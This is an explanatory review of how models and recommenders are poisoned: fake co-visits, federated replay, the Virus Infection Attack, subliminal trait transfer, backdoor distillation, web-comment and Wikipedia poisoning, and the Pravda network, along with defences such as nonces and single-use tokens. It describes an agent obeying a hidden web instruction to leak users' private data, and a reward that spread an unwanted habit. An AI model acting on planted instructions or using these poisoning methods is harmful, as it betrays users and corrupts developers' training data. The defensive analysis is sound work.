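The best evidence from commercial systems involves repeated actions sent as new requests, rather than replays of old ones. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked features such as "People who viewed this also viewed". Their script opened the pages of two items one after the other, so the website recorded that a visitor had looked at both. Each request was for a real page, but the visits didn't reflect real interest in the items.

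Such recommenders keep count of these joint visits, or co-visits, and often score the similarity of items i and j as

s = w_ij / (w_i · w_j),

where w_ij is the number of co-visits and w_i and w_j are the total visits to each item. Dividing by total visits favours less popular items, which also makes them cheaper to promote. Suppose a popular video's recommendations include a rival with 500 views, 50 of them shared with the popular video. An attacker wants to promote a video that has 100 views, none of them shared. After m fake co-visits, the attacker's video ranks higher if

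m / (100 + m) > 50 / 500,

because the popular video's own views cancel out. Twelve fake co-visits are enough to beat the rival's 50 real ones. YouTube's published design excluded videos with very few views, so an attacker might first have to raise the total.

The researchers spent about a week estimating missing information about the recommenders and then three weeks attacking YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they tried to promote 20 items and demote another 20. They sent YouTube about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours from a single computer, kept the videos playing for about three minutes, and varied their apparent location with a VPN that cost around $10 a month. On average, each promoted video entered the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others. Changes took one to two days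 to appear.

This shows that repeated ordinary actions could change what commercial systems recommended to other people. The researchers varied the timing and order of their visits to avoid filters, so their results don't establish that copied messages would have worked. The recommenders also relied on counts, which each extra event changes more directly than it would change a language model's weights. YouTube had already described a more complex system based on deep learning, and Yang, Gong and Cai did not know whether their attack would affect it.

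### Replayed updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which combines them. *EncCluster* (2024) defines replay as recording a device's update and submitting it again in a later round, and warns that this could expose private data or distort learning. In its worked example, which concerns only privacy, a dishonest server reuses two participants' old updates to isolate a third participant's new one.

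*DIST-FL* (2026) describes another replay by the server, which works even if the server combines updates inside protected hardware. The server runs the calculation once with all k participants and again with one left out. If G₁ and G₂ are the two averages, the missing participant's update is

W = k·G₁ − (k − 1)·G₂.

For example, if three participants send the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. Without the last participant, the average is 3, so the last number must be 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. The attack replays genuine inputs, but it reveals data without changing the shared model.

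Free-riding is closer to an attack on the model, though it is not a replay of another participant's update. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) considers participants who do no training and return the model they received, sometimes with added noise. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, says that repeatedly returning the same model can degrade performance. If the server weights everyone equally and 5 of 50 participants return the model unchanged, that round makes only 90% of the progress it would have made without them, which slows learning without changing its direction. Replaying an old update could push the model in an old direction again, but the same brief search found no experiment that measured this.

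The usual defence is to tie each update to its round. In *Chu-ko-nu* (2024), a protocol for combining updates privately, participants include a timestamp and the round number in the calculation that authenticates a message, so an update from round 7 fails the check if it is replayed in round 8.

### Signed timestamps and nonces

Fingerprint's *Introducing Ingress Replay Protection* (2025) describes how attackers also replay data from ordinary browsers to get past the company's fraud checks. The attacker records everything a real user's browser sends to Fingerprint, then submits it again and receives the same clean result. Fingerprint now stores identifiers from incoming requests for a short time and flags suspicious reuse. The company sells this service and gives no figures on how common the attack is.

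Fingerprint doesn't block flagged requests by default, because a blocked attacker would know to try something else. A training pipeline could likewise accept a suspicious vote as usual but leave it out of the training set.

An operator can get stronger protection by requiring a signed timestamp on each vote. The user's app adds the current time to the vote and signs both together. The server rejects any vote that has an invalid signature or is more than, say, five minutes old. An attacker who captures a vote can't change the time without invalidating the signature, but can still send 200 copies before the five minutes are up.

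To close that gap, the app puts a nonce, a long random number, inside the signed part of the vote. The server looks the number up in a store of recent nonces, rejects the vote if it finds a match, and otherwise saves the number. It has to look up and save the number in one operation, or two copies of the vote that reach different servers at the same moment could both pass.

The timestamp keeps this store small. Since the server rejects anything older than five minutes, it can delete each nonce once that time has passed. At Tab's volume of 400 million requests a day, the average number of entries is

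400,000,000 / 86,400 × 300 ≈ 1.4 million,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day and 300 the number in five minutes. With 16 bytes for each nonce and 8 for its expiry time, the entries take up about 33 megabytes, before the overhead of the database. Busy periods would need several times as much, which is still little for a modern server. Without timestamps, the server would have to keep every nonce indefinitely, adding about 146 billion a year.

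These checks work against someone who has captured another user's vote, but not against a malicious user whose own app can sign a new time and nonce for each copy.

### Retries and single-use feedback tokens

Duplicates also arise by accident. An app sends a vote and the server saves it, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. Without the confirmation, the app sends the vote again. If the retry has a new nonce, the server accepts both messages and the log contains two votes.

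Accidental duplicates do little harm if they affect all votes equally. If 10% of the 1,000 votes in the earlier example arrive twice, the log contains 440 upvotes in 1,100 votes, which is still 40%. But if a fault in the upvote button duplicates only upvotes, at the same 10% rate, the log contains 440 upvotes in 1,040 votes, or 42.3%, so the training data is biased even though nobody has attacked the system.

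An idempotency key solves this by identifying the vote instead of the message. The app creates the key when the user clicks and sends the same key with every retry. The server saves the first copy and answers later ones with the original confirmation, without adding another row. The key should stay with the vote in the log so that a training job can remove duplicates that arise later, for example when another program reads a file twice. The server has to keep each key for as long as the app might retry, which could be until the next day.

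A malicious user can still invent a new key for every copy if the app chooses the keys. A single-use feedback token takes that choice away:

1. When the server sends an answer, it creates a token and records the account, the answer, the checkpoint that produced it and an expiry date.
2. The app returns the token with the user's vote.
3. The server checks that the token is valid for that account and answer, then saves the vote and marks the token as used in one operation.
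4. If the token arrives again, the server keeps the existing vote or replaces it, but never adds another.

The 200 copied upvotes would then count as one, and the user would have to obtain 200 answers to cast 200 votes. An attacker also couldn't move a vote from one answer to another, and the operator could exclude votes on old checkpoints.

### Removing duplicate content

Operators can also check the content of the training set for duplicates. To remove exact duplicates, software calculates a digest of each record and keeps one record per digest. If the digest includes the arrival time, two copies of a vote get different digests and both remain. If it includes only the question, the answer and the verdict, the software also removes honest votes. In the original example, 400 upvotes and 600 downvotes on the same answer would become one of each, changing the share of upvotes from 40% to 50%,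 the same error that the replay caused. For votes, the digest should therefore include the account and the identifier of the answer.

Near duplicates are harder to find. A common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of runs two texts share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. With three-word runs, changing one word in the middle of a 100-word text gives a similarity of 95/101, or 94%. Changing the second word of a six-word text gives 2/6, or 33%. A threshold between these two values catches only the long pair, while one low enough to catch both may also delete honest questions that happen to use similar wording. Developers who repeat good data on purpose have to remove duplicates first and add the repeats afterwards.

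The freshness checks don't stop a user from asking the same question again and voting on the new answer. This is a new event, with a current time, a new nonce and idempotency key, and a token issued by the server. Honest users also repeat questions. The fake visits to YouTube would have passed these checks because they, too, were new events.

The operator can instead limit how much one account can contribute on one subject. Yang, Gong and Cai suggest capping the number of co-visits that a registered user can add to each pair of items. With a cap of one per pair, ten fake accounts, the number they used on eBay, would fall two short of the 12 co-visits needed in the example above, so the attacker would have to register more. A cap also discards some honest activity, and it works only as well as the operator can recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

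## How do a model's bad outputs get back into training?

A model's bad outputs get back into training when developers use its outputs as examples for another model or for its own next version. A developer may reuse a model's best answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Agent developers save runs that completed their task and train on them. People also publish text written by models, which developers may later collect from the web as training data.

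A bad output enters the next training set only if it passes the developer's selection process, which may use a reward, a quality filter or a check that the agent finished its task. In the best-documented case, a reward happened to favour an unwanted habit.

### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, mainly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a training mistake that involved no attacker.

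After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

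The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words, and the reward tended to be higher for those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training the creature words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The coin-flip attack relied on the same kind of spread.

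The model produced more creature words because training rewarded them. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, which made the words even more likely. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, though most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

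OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This took the instruction away from users but left the creature words in the training data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it instead added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that bans talk of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

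The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is strong, but how much the reused examples added is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a version of GPT-5.5 trained without them. The faulty reward may also still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began.

An attacker usually can't change the rewards a company uses in training, but could look for a style that a reward already favours and get the model to express a false claim in that style. A claim less noticeable than the goblins could persist through several releases before anyone looked for its cause.

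### Planting text in synthetic data

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether an attacker who poisons one model can also poison a second model trained on its answers. They fine-tuned an upstream model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. They then asked it ordinary questions, which the attacker did not control, to produce synthetic data (training data written by a model) for a downstream model.

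With ordinary poisoning, very little of the planted text reached the synthetic data. When the attacker tried to make the upstream model praise Donald Trump, for instance, only 0.2% of its answers contained the planted text, because most of the questions had nothing to do with him. In the four cases that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of the questions in large public datasets concerned the poisoned subject. Poisoning more of the upstream data would not solve this problem, because it doesn't change which questions the downstream developer asks.

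The Virus Infection Attack (VIA) instead inserts the planted text into answers to unrelated questions. The attacker looks for phrases that are common in the training data but have many different continuations, since the model is then less certain what should come next. Each phrase gets the score

S = log N(phrase) − log N(phrase with its most common continuation),

where N is the number of times the words appear in the data. A phrase that appears 1,000 times and has the same continuation only 10 times scores log 100, or 4.6. If the same continuation follows it 900 times, it scores only 0.1. The attacker inserts the planted text after a high-scoring phrase.

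The table shows the share of synthetic answers that contained the planted text.

| Planted content | Ordinary poisoned answers | VIA, text added at the end | VIA, text added after a chosen four-word phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a public figure | 0.2% | 78% | 86% |
| A false value for the constant e | 0.2% | 0.2% | 62% |
| A recommendation of one company | 0.06% | 73% | 88% |

Adding the text at the end worked almost as well as the search in two of the three tests, so an attacker may not need a sophisticated method. But if most answers to unrelated questions praise the same politician, a developer who reads ten of them will probably notice. Liang and colleagues also used a language model to write linking text around the insertion. This made the insertion harder for a simple filter to detect, but in the praise test it cut the share of answers containing the planted text from 58%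 to 23%.

VIA also made the attack on the upstream model less reliable. The version that put praise in 86% of synthetic answers succeeded 54% of the time in direct tests of that model. Liang and colleagues avoided this trade-off in some backdoor attacks by inserting half of the poison into ordinary answers and leaving the other half as separate examples.

The VIA paper reports that VIA raises attack success on downstream models to about the same level as on upstream ones, but warns that the half-and-half version does not guarantee this. The experiments also favoured the attacker because the downstream developer's questions came from the same datasets as the upstream training data, so phrases common in one were likely to be common in the other.

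### Traits hidden in unrelated outputs

A model's outputs can pass on a trait without mentioning it, so searching for planted text won't help in such cases. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs on an unrelated subject. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in *Nature* in 2026.

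In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the original procedure. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. After discarding every answer that contained anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked questions such as what its favourite animal was, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

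Cloud and colleagues attributed this transfer of traits to the two models' shared starting weights. If a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, training on the teacher's outputs can make it more like the teacher, even when the outputs are only numbers. Their attempts to transfer traits between independently trained models mostly failed, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

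Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transfer between OLMo and Qwen in both directions. In four of the six tests, the student named the animal less often than before. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a bias can transfer between different base models through number lists alone, but the effect is usually much weaker than when the models share a base. They trained many students on number lists from teachers biased toward an animal, then counted the students whose preference for that animal was stronger than any control student's. With small Pythia models, 97% of students passed this test when teacher and student had the same base model, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage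 points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few students changed much more, by up to 61 points.

It mattered less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes text and the teacher supplies the probability of every possible next token at each position. The student adjusts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities contain far more information than the numbers do, including the probability the teacher gave the word "bear" at each point. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, so much of the signal was visible in the probabilities, though not in the text.

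The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. With the most effective matrix size, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. The figure fell to 13% when they left out the standing instruction used during training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

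In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to text that a developer might use. They told a teacher model to favour a chosen subject and give short answers to ordinary requests, such as explaining a term or rewriting a sentence. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or that another model classified as favourable to it, then trained student models from several families on the rest.

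The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the chosen subject as its favourite after training on answers from Gemma 3. Training on clean answers left the rate near zero.

| Subject | After removing a random tenth of the answers | After another model rewrote every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% |
| The United Kingdom | 50% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% |

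These results show that a hidden preference can pass between unrelated models through ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between subjects and styles of writing, but they have not identified which features of the text carry the preference.

The attacker needs to control a large share of the training data. Unless stated otherwise, every answer in these training sets came from the biased teacher. When the researchers added clean answers, success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A user who gets a few conversations into a company's log would therefore achieve little this way. But a developer that takes all its training answers from one compromised teacher gives the attacker the same conditions as in the experiment.

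### Distilling from a teacher with a backdoor

A student model trained on a backdoored teacher's normal answers may have no examples of the bad behaviour to copy. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors largely failed to pass to students, probably because their triggers rarely occurred in the distillation data. An attacker who anticipated the kind of data a developer would use could design triggers that did pass.

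In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied distillation with data that does contain the trigger. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing the letters "tq", then distilled each into a smaller student using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which included the trigger. When the letters came at the end of the prompt, the students refused 95–97% of the time.

In two of the three model families, Llama and Gemma, the students learned the backdoor mostly from the poisoned examples rather than from the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained other students without a teacher on the same prompts, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 that contained the trigger. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87–93% of the time.

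The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, did depend on its teacher. It refused about 10% of the time without a teacher, 62% when trained on the teacher's text, and 95% when it also learned from the teacher's token probabilities. The students trained only on the teacher's text had seen the same refusals as those without a teacher, so the difference between them came from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model can fit text from its own model family more easily than human writing, which leaves more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples.

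The backdoor passed to the students less reliably when the trigger appeared at random places in the prompt. The Qwen student then refused 16% of the time, the Llama student 47% and the Gemma student 79%. Students could also copy the behaviour imprecisely. In the setup where the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Qwen student refused 44% of prompts that ended in a different pair of letters.

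On-policy distillation may be harder to inspect because the student writes the training text. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a backdoored teacher and possibly some data to use with it. The harmful influence comes through the teacher's scores, so the attacker doesn't need to control the student's training settings or provide malicious answers.

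### Successful agent runs

To train an agent, developers often let a strong model, the teacher, use websites and software tools, then train a smaller model on records of what the teacher did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which the attacker controls only a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The attacker hides an instruction in it to send the user's private information to an outside server. If the teacher obeys and still completes its task, the record can enter the training set as a good example.

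They tried this on customer-service tasks from τ-Bench and web-browsing tasks from WebArena, two standard tests for agents.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training examples from the teacher | about 4,000 | about 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Student obeyed the hidden instruction before training | 17% | 41% |
| Student obeyed it after training | 100% | 92% |
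| Tasks completed before training | 23% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 44% | 16% |

Language models filtered the WebArena records in two steps. The first step wrote a goal to fit what the agent had done, and the second rated how well the record matched that goal. Many poisoned records passed because leaking data doesn't stop an agent from finishing its task. The student's task performance also improved greatly, so a developer might have no reason to suspect the data.

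Keeping only successful runs for training offers more protection when the malicious action interferes with the task. In a related test, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the training data directly to make the agent visit the attacker's website. The agent did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks, so this filter would discard most records of the behaviour.

The main test used the same hidden instruction as the training. It therefore shows that the student became more likely to obey that instruction, but not that it would leak data without being told to. Boisvert and colleagues compared the trained student with the untrained one, so some of the increase may have come from the student learning to use the tools, which clean examples would also have taught it.

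### When a behaviour grows from round to round

If a developer repeats the process, a planted behaviour may spread or die out, depending on whether selection makes it more or less common in each new training set than in the last.

Suppose a share p of the training examples show the behaviour, and the trained model shows it in the same share of its outputs. Selection keeps those outputs s times as often as others. The selected outputs make up a fraction m of the next training set, and the rest is fresh data without the behaviour. The share in the next training set is then

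p′ = m·s·p / [1 + (s − 1)p].

While the behaviour is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so each round multiplies the behaviour's share by about m·s. The share grows if m·s is greater than 1. The table shows a behaviour that starts in 1% of the examples, with rates chosen only for illustration.

| How much selection favours it (s) | Share of model outputs in the data (m) | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
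|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.97% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.13% |

In the third row, selection favours the behaviour, but the fresh data dilutes it slightly faster than it grows. The goblin reward made s greater than 1 for creature words, and filtering those words out brought s close to 0. OpenAI hasn't published how common the words were in successive training sets, so the actual growth rate is unknown.

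Real models don't always reproduce a behaviour at the rate in their training data. In the praise test, VIA poisoned 2% of the training data, and the planted text appeared in 86% of the outputs, a 43-fold increase before any selection. With ordinary poisoning, the share fell from 2% to 0.2%, so selection would have to favour the planted text about tenfold to keep it at 2%.

Sometimes users do the selecting. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse a company that shows users several outputs and trains its next model on the ones they choose. A rival pays some users to choose badly. If each user sees a very large number of outputs and the company adds no fresh data, the share of a particular output is multiplied in each round by

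(1 − φ)h + φa,

where φ is the fraction of malicious users. The numbers h and a are how strongly honest and malicious users favour that output, with 1 meaning no more than average. For example, if honest users choose it half as often as the average output and malicious users choose it five times as often, the factor is 0.5 + 4.5φ. The output becomes more common when more than a ninth of users are malicious. Its advantage shrinks as it spreads, because malicious users then have fewer other outputs to prefer it to.

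Wei and Zhang prove that the model still improves for honest users if the two groups' preferences are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, that guarantee no longer holds, even when real data is mixed in. Real data can still slow the attack, as the table shows, but strong enough selection can outweigh this effect.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a different problem, in which a model repeatedly trained on model outputs loses the quality and variety of the original data. It can happen without an attacker and without selection for any behaviour. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a rare subject, and a developer trains the next version on 100 answers chosen at random. The chance that none mentions the subject is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does and the developer adds no other data, later versions can't learn the subject from the training set. Larger samples make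 this less likely for any one subject, but they also contain rarer subjects that can still disappear.

Model collapse could remove a rare poisoned behaviour along with other rare material. Amplification makes one behaviour more common, and the model may otherwise keep working well, as OpenAI's model did while its outputs mentioned goblins more often.

Keeping real data in the training set limits collapse. Wei and Zhang cite several studies, including those by Bertrand and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that mixing real and synthetic data stabilises repeated training and keeps the model closer to the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proposed accumulating data over successive rounds.

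But accumulating data could make poisoning harder to remove if the archive includes old model outputs as well as real data. A poisoned answer from one round would stay in the training set for every later round. To avoid this, a developer has to record which examples came from a model, and from which version, when saving them. That is much harder for text collected from the web, where it may be unclear who or what wrote a page.

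## Can text planted on the public web reach the next model?

Text planted on the public web can probably reach a model's training data, although the evidence comes from simulations. Developers collect most of their pre-training text from the web, where anyone can publish. Planted text enters the training set only if a crawler (software that downloads web pages automatically) finds it and the developer's filters keep it. Real campaigns have mostly shown that a chatbot with web search will repeat claims from a planted page, which requires no change to the model's weights.

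### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to get chosen material into a known dataset. The first, split-view poisoning, works because the publisher of a large image dataset usually releases a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. The attacker can't change the captions because they are part of the published list.

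At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. Some of COYO-700M's domains had already expired by the day it came out, because its list of image URLs had taken nearly a year to collect. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day for under $1,000.

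To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten lists and logged the requests. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The researchers' own servers returned only an error message. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, the same number of replacements made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

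The other attack, frontrunning, times a false edit to Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and offers developers regular snapshots instead. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the software copied it. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, the English snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach article i:

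t_i ≈ t₀ + (t_i,prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot and "prev" marks the times for the previous one. If the software reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will reach it about five hours into the next.

Most of these estimates were accurate to within about 30 minutes, while 32% of reversions took editors more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing speed would probably stop anyone from reaching these totals. A targeted attack would need far fewer articles. Editors undo only half of vandalism within five minutes but about 90% within a day, so Wikipedia could prevent much of the damage by holding each snapshot for a day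 and applying trusted moderators' corrections.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of the datasets. They found one suspicious domain, which a speculator was using to show advertisements. Six datasets now include hashes, which let a downloader detect a changed image.

Both attacks depend on knowing which pages a dataset includes, and those pages may be a small part of a language model's training data. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the open Olmo models.

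### From a comment section to a training set

An attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will use can post on a great many of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on an ordinary website would end up in training data. The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), calls its method HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

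P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

Common Crawl's public archive supplies most of the text in several open training sets. Researchers used software to search about 182,000 pages that Common Crawl collected in late 2025, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to separate a page's text from its menus and code. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

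The last number combines three of Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and the proportion of symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. A filter that discards non-English pages kept 40.4% of those. A classifier that scores writing quality then kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% of the original pages.

The result is 0.13%, or about one page in 740. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match the product of the three stages but makes little practical difference.) Graf and colleagues set the attacker a target of 250 surviving documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to plant a backdoor. That requires

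250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts. Most of these would end immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would place only about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments, which is well within reach of an automated script.

The 3.4% figure is the weakest of the three, because a comment section doesn't guarantee that a stranger's post will appear. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments had a form open to people without an account. An attacker limited to those forms would have to try about 820,000 pages, assuming those pages survive filtering as often as the others. Spam filters and moderators would also block some posts. To avoid harming users of real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, a common program for running websites, with settings that let anyone comment.

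But an attacker doesn't have to choose pages at random. The language filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, and someone targeting an English-language model could avoid most of that loss by choosing pages in English.

Improving the comment itself seems to help less. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. This is probably because the filters assess a whole page, and one short comment changes it very little. For the same reason, they are poor at catching false comments, and a comment with the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia passed. Removing duplicate documents also made no difference, and a filter that compares whole pages would probably miss the same comment on two different sites.

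Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments from pages before training. Some may already do this, though it would remove useful discussions along with the spam. The estimate covers only Dolma 3's filters, and companies that keep their methods private may remove more text or less.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that online advertising doesn't work as a route into text datasets, even though advertising networks sell space on a huge number of pages. They examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. In 93% of cases, the slot was an empty placeholder. A visitor's browser fills it by running a script, but Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts.

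The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The test did not cover sponsored articles or ads that a website's owner places directly, which may appear as ordinary text.

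A comment that gets through the filters may still change before training, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. The new version replaces or supplements the original. To test what this rewriting removes, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

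| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer to a question containing a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |

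Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors that depend on an unusual string of letters, but much less well against a plain opinion, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning. In the second row, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents even though the trigger usually disappeared.

### The effect on trained models

Graf and colleagues next tested whether such opinions would affect a model. They wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into web text from Dolma 3. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on this mixture, then used supervised fine-tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. To measure the effect, they compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped.

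Clean models preferred the attacker's company 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added when it made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Before SFT, 0.001% | Before SFT, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
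| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before SFT, the higher dose shifted every model by about 20 points. After SFT, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The researchers tested only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, so the remaining one to three points in the larger models are weak evidence of a lasting effect.

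These exchanges carried the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily find. Versions without labels, which look more like real comments, affected models about as strongly before SFT. After SFT, their effect disappeared in the largest model, with a final difference of −0.3 points.

The experiments also used larger doses than the figure of 190,000 attempts might suggest. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens each, that is about 10,000 comments, 40 times the target of 250. By HALFLIFE's estimates, an attacker would have to try more than 7 million pages and place about 250,000 comments to reach that dose. A model that trains on more text would need proportionally more comments to reach the same share, although the effect may not depend on the share. The experiments show that ordinary-looking comments can bias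 a small model before SFT, but they give little reason to think that a modest comment campaign would bias a finished chatbot's answers about Renault.

### The Pravda network

The best-known real campaign involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It appears to have few human readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

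The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots instead of people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. Its researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming".

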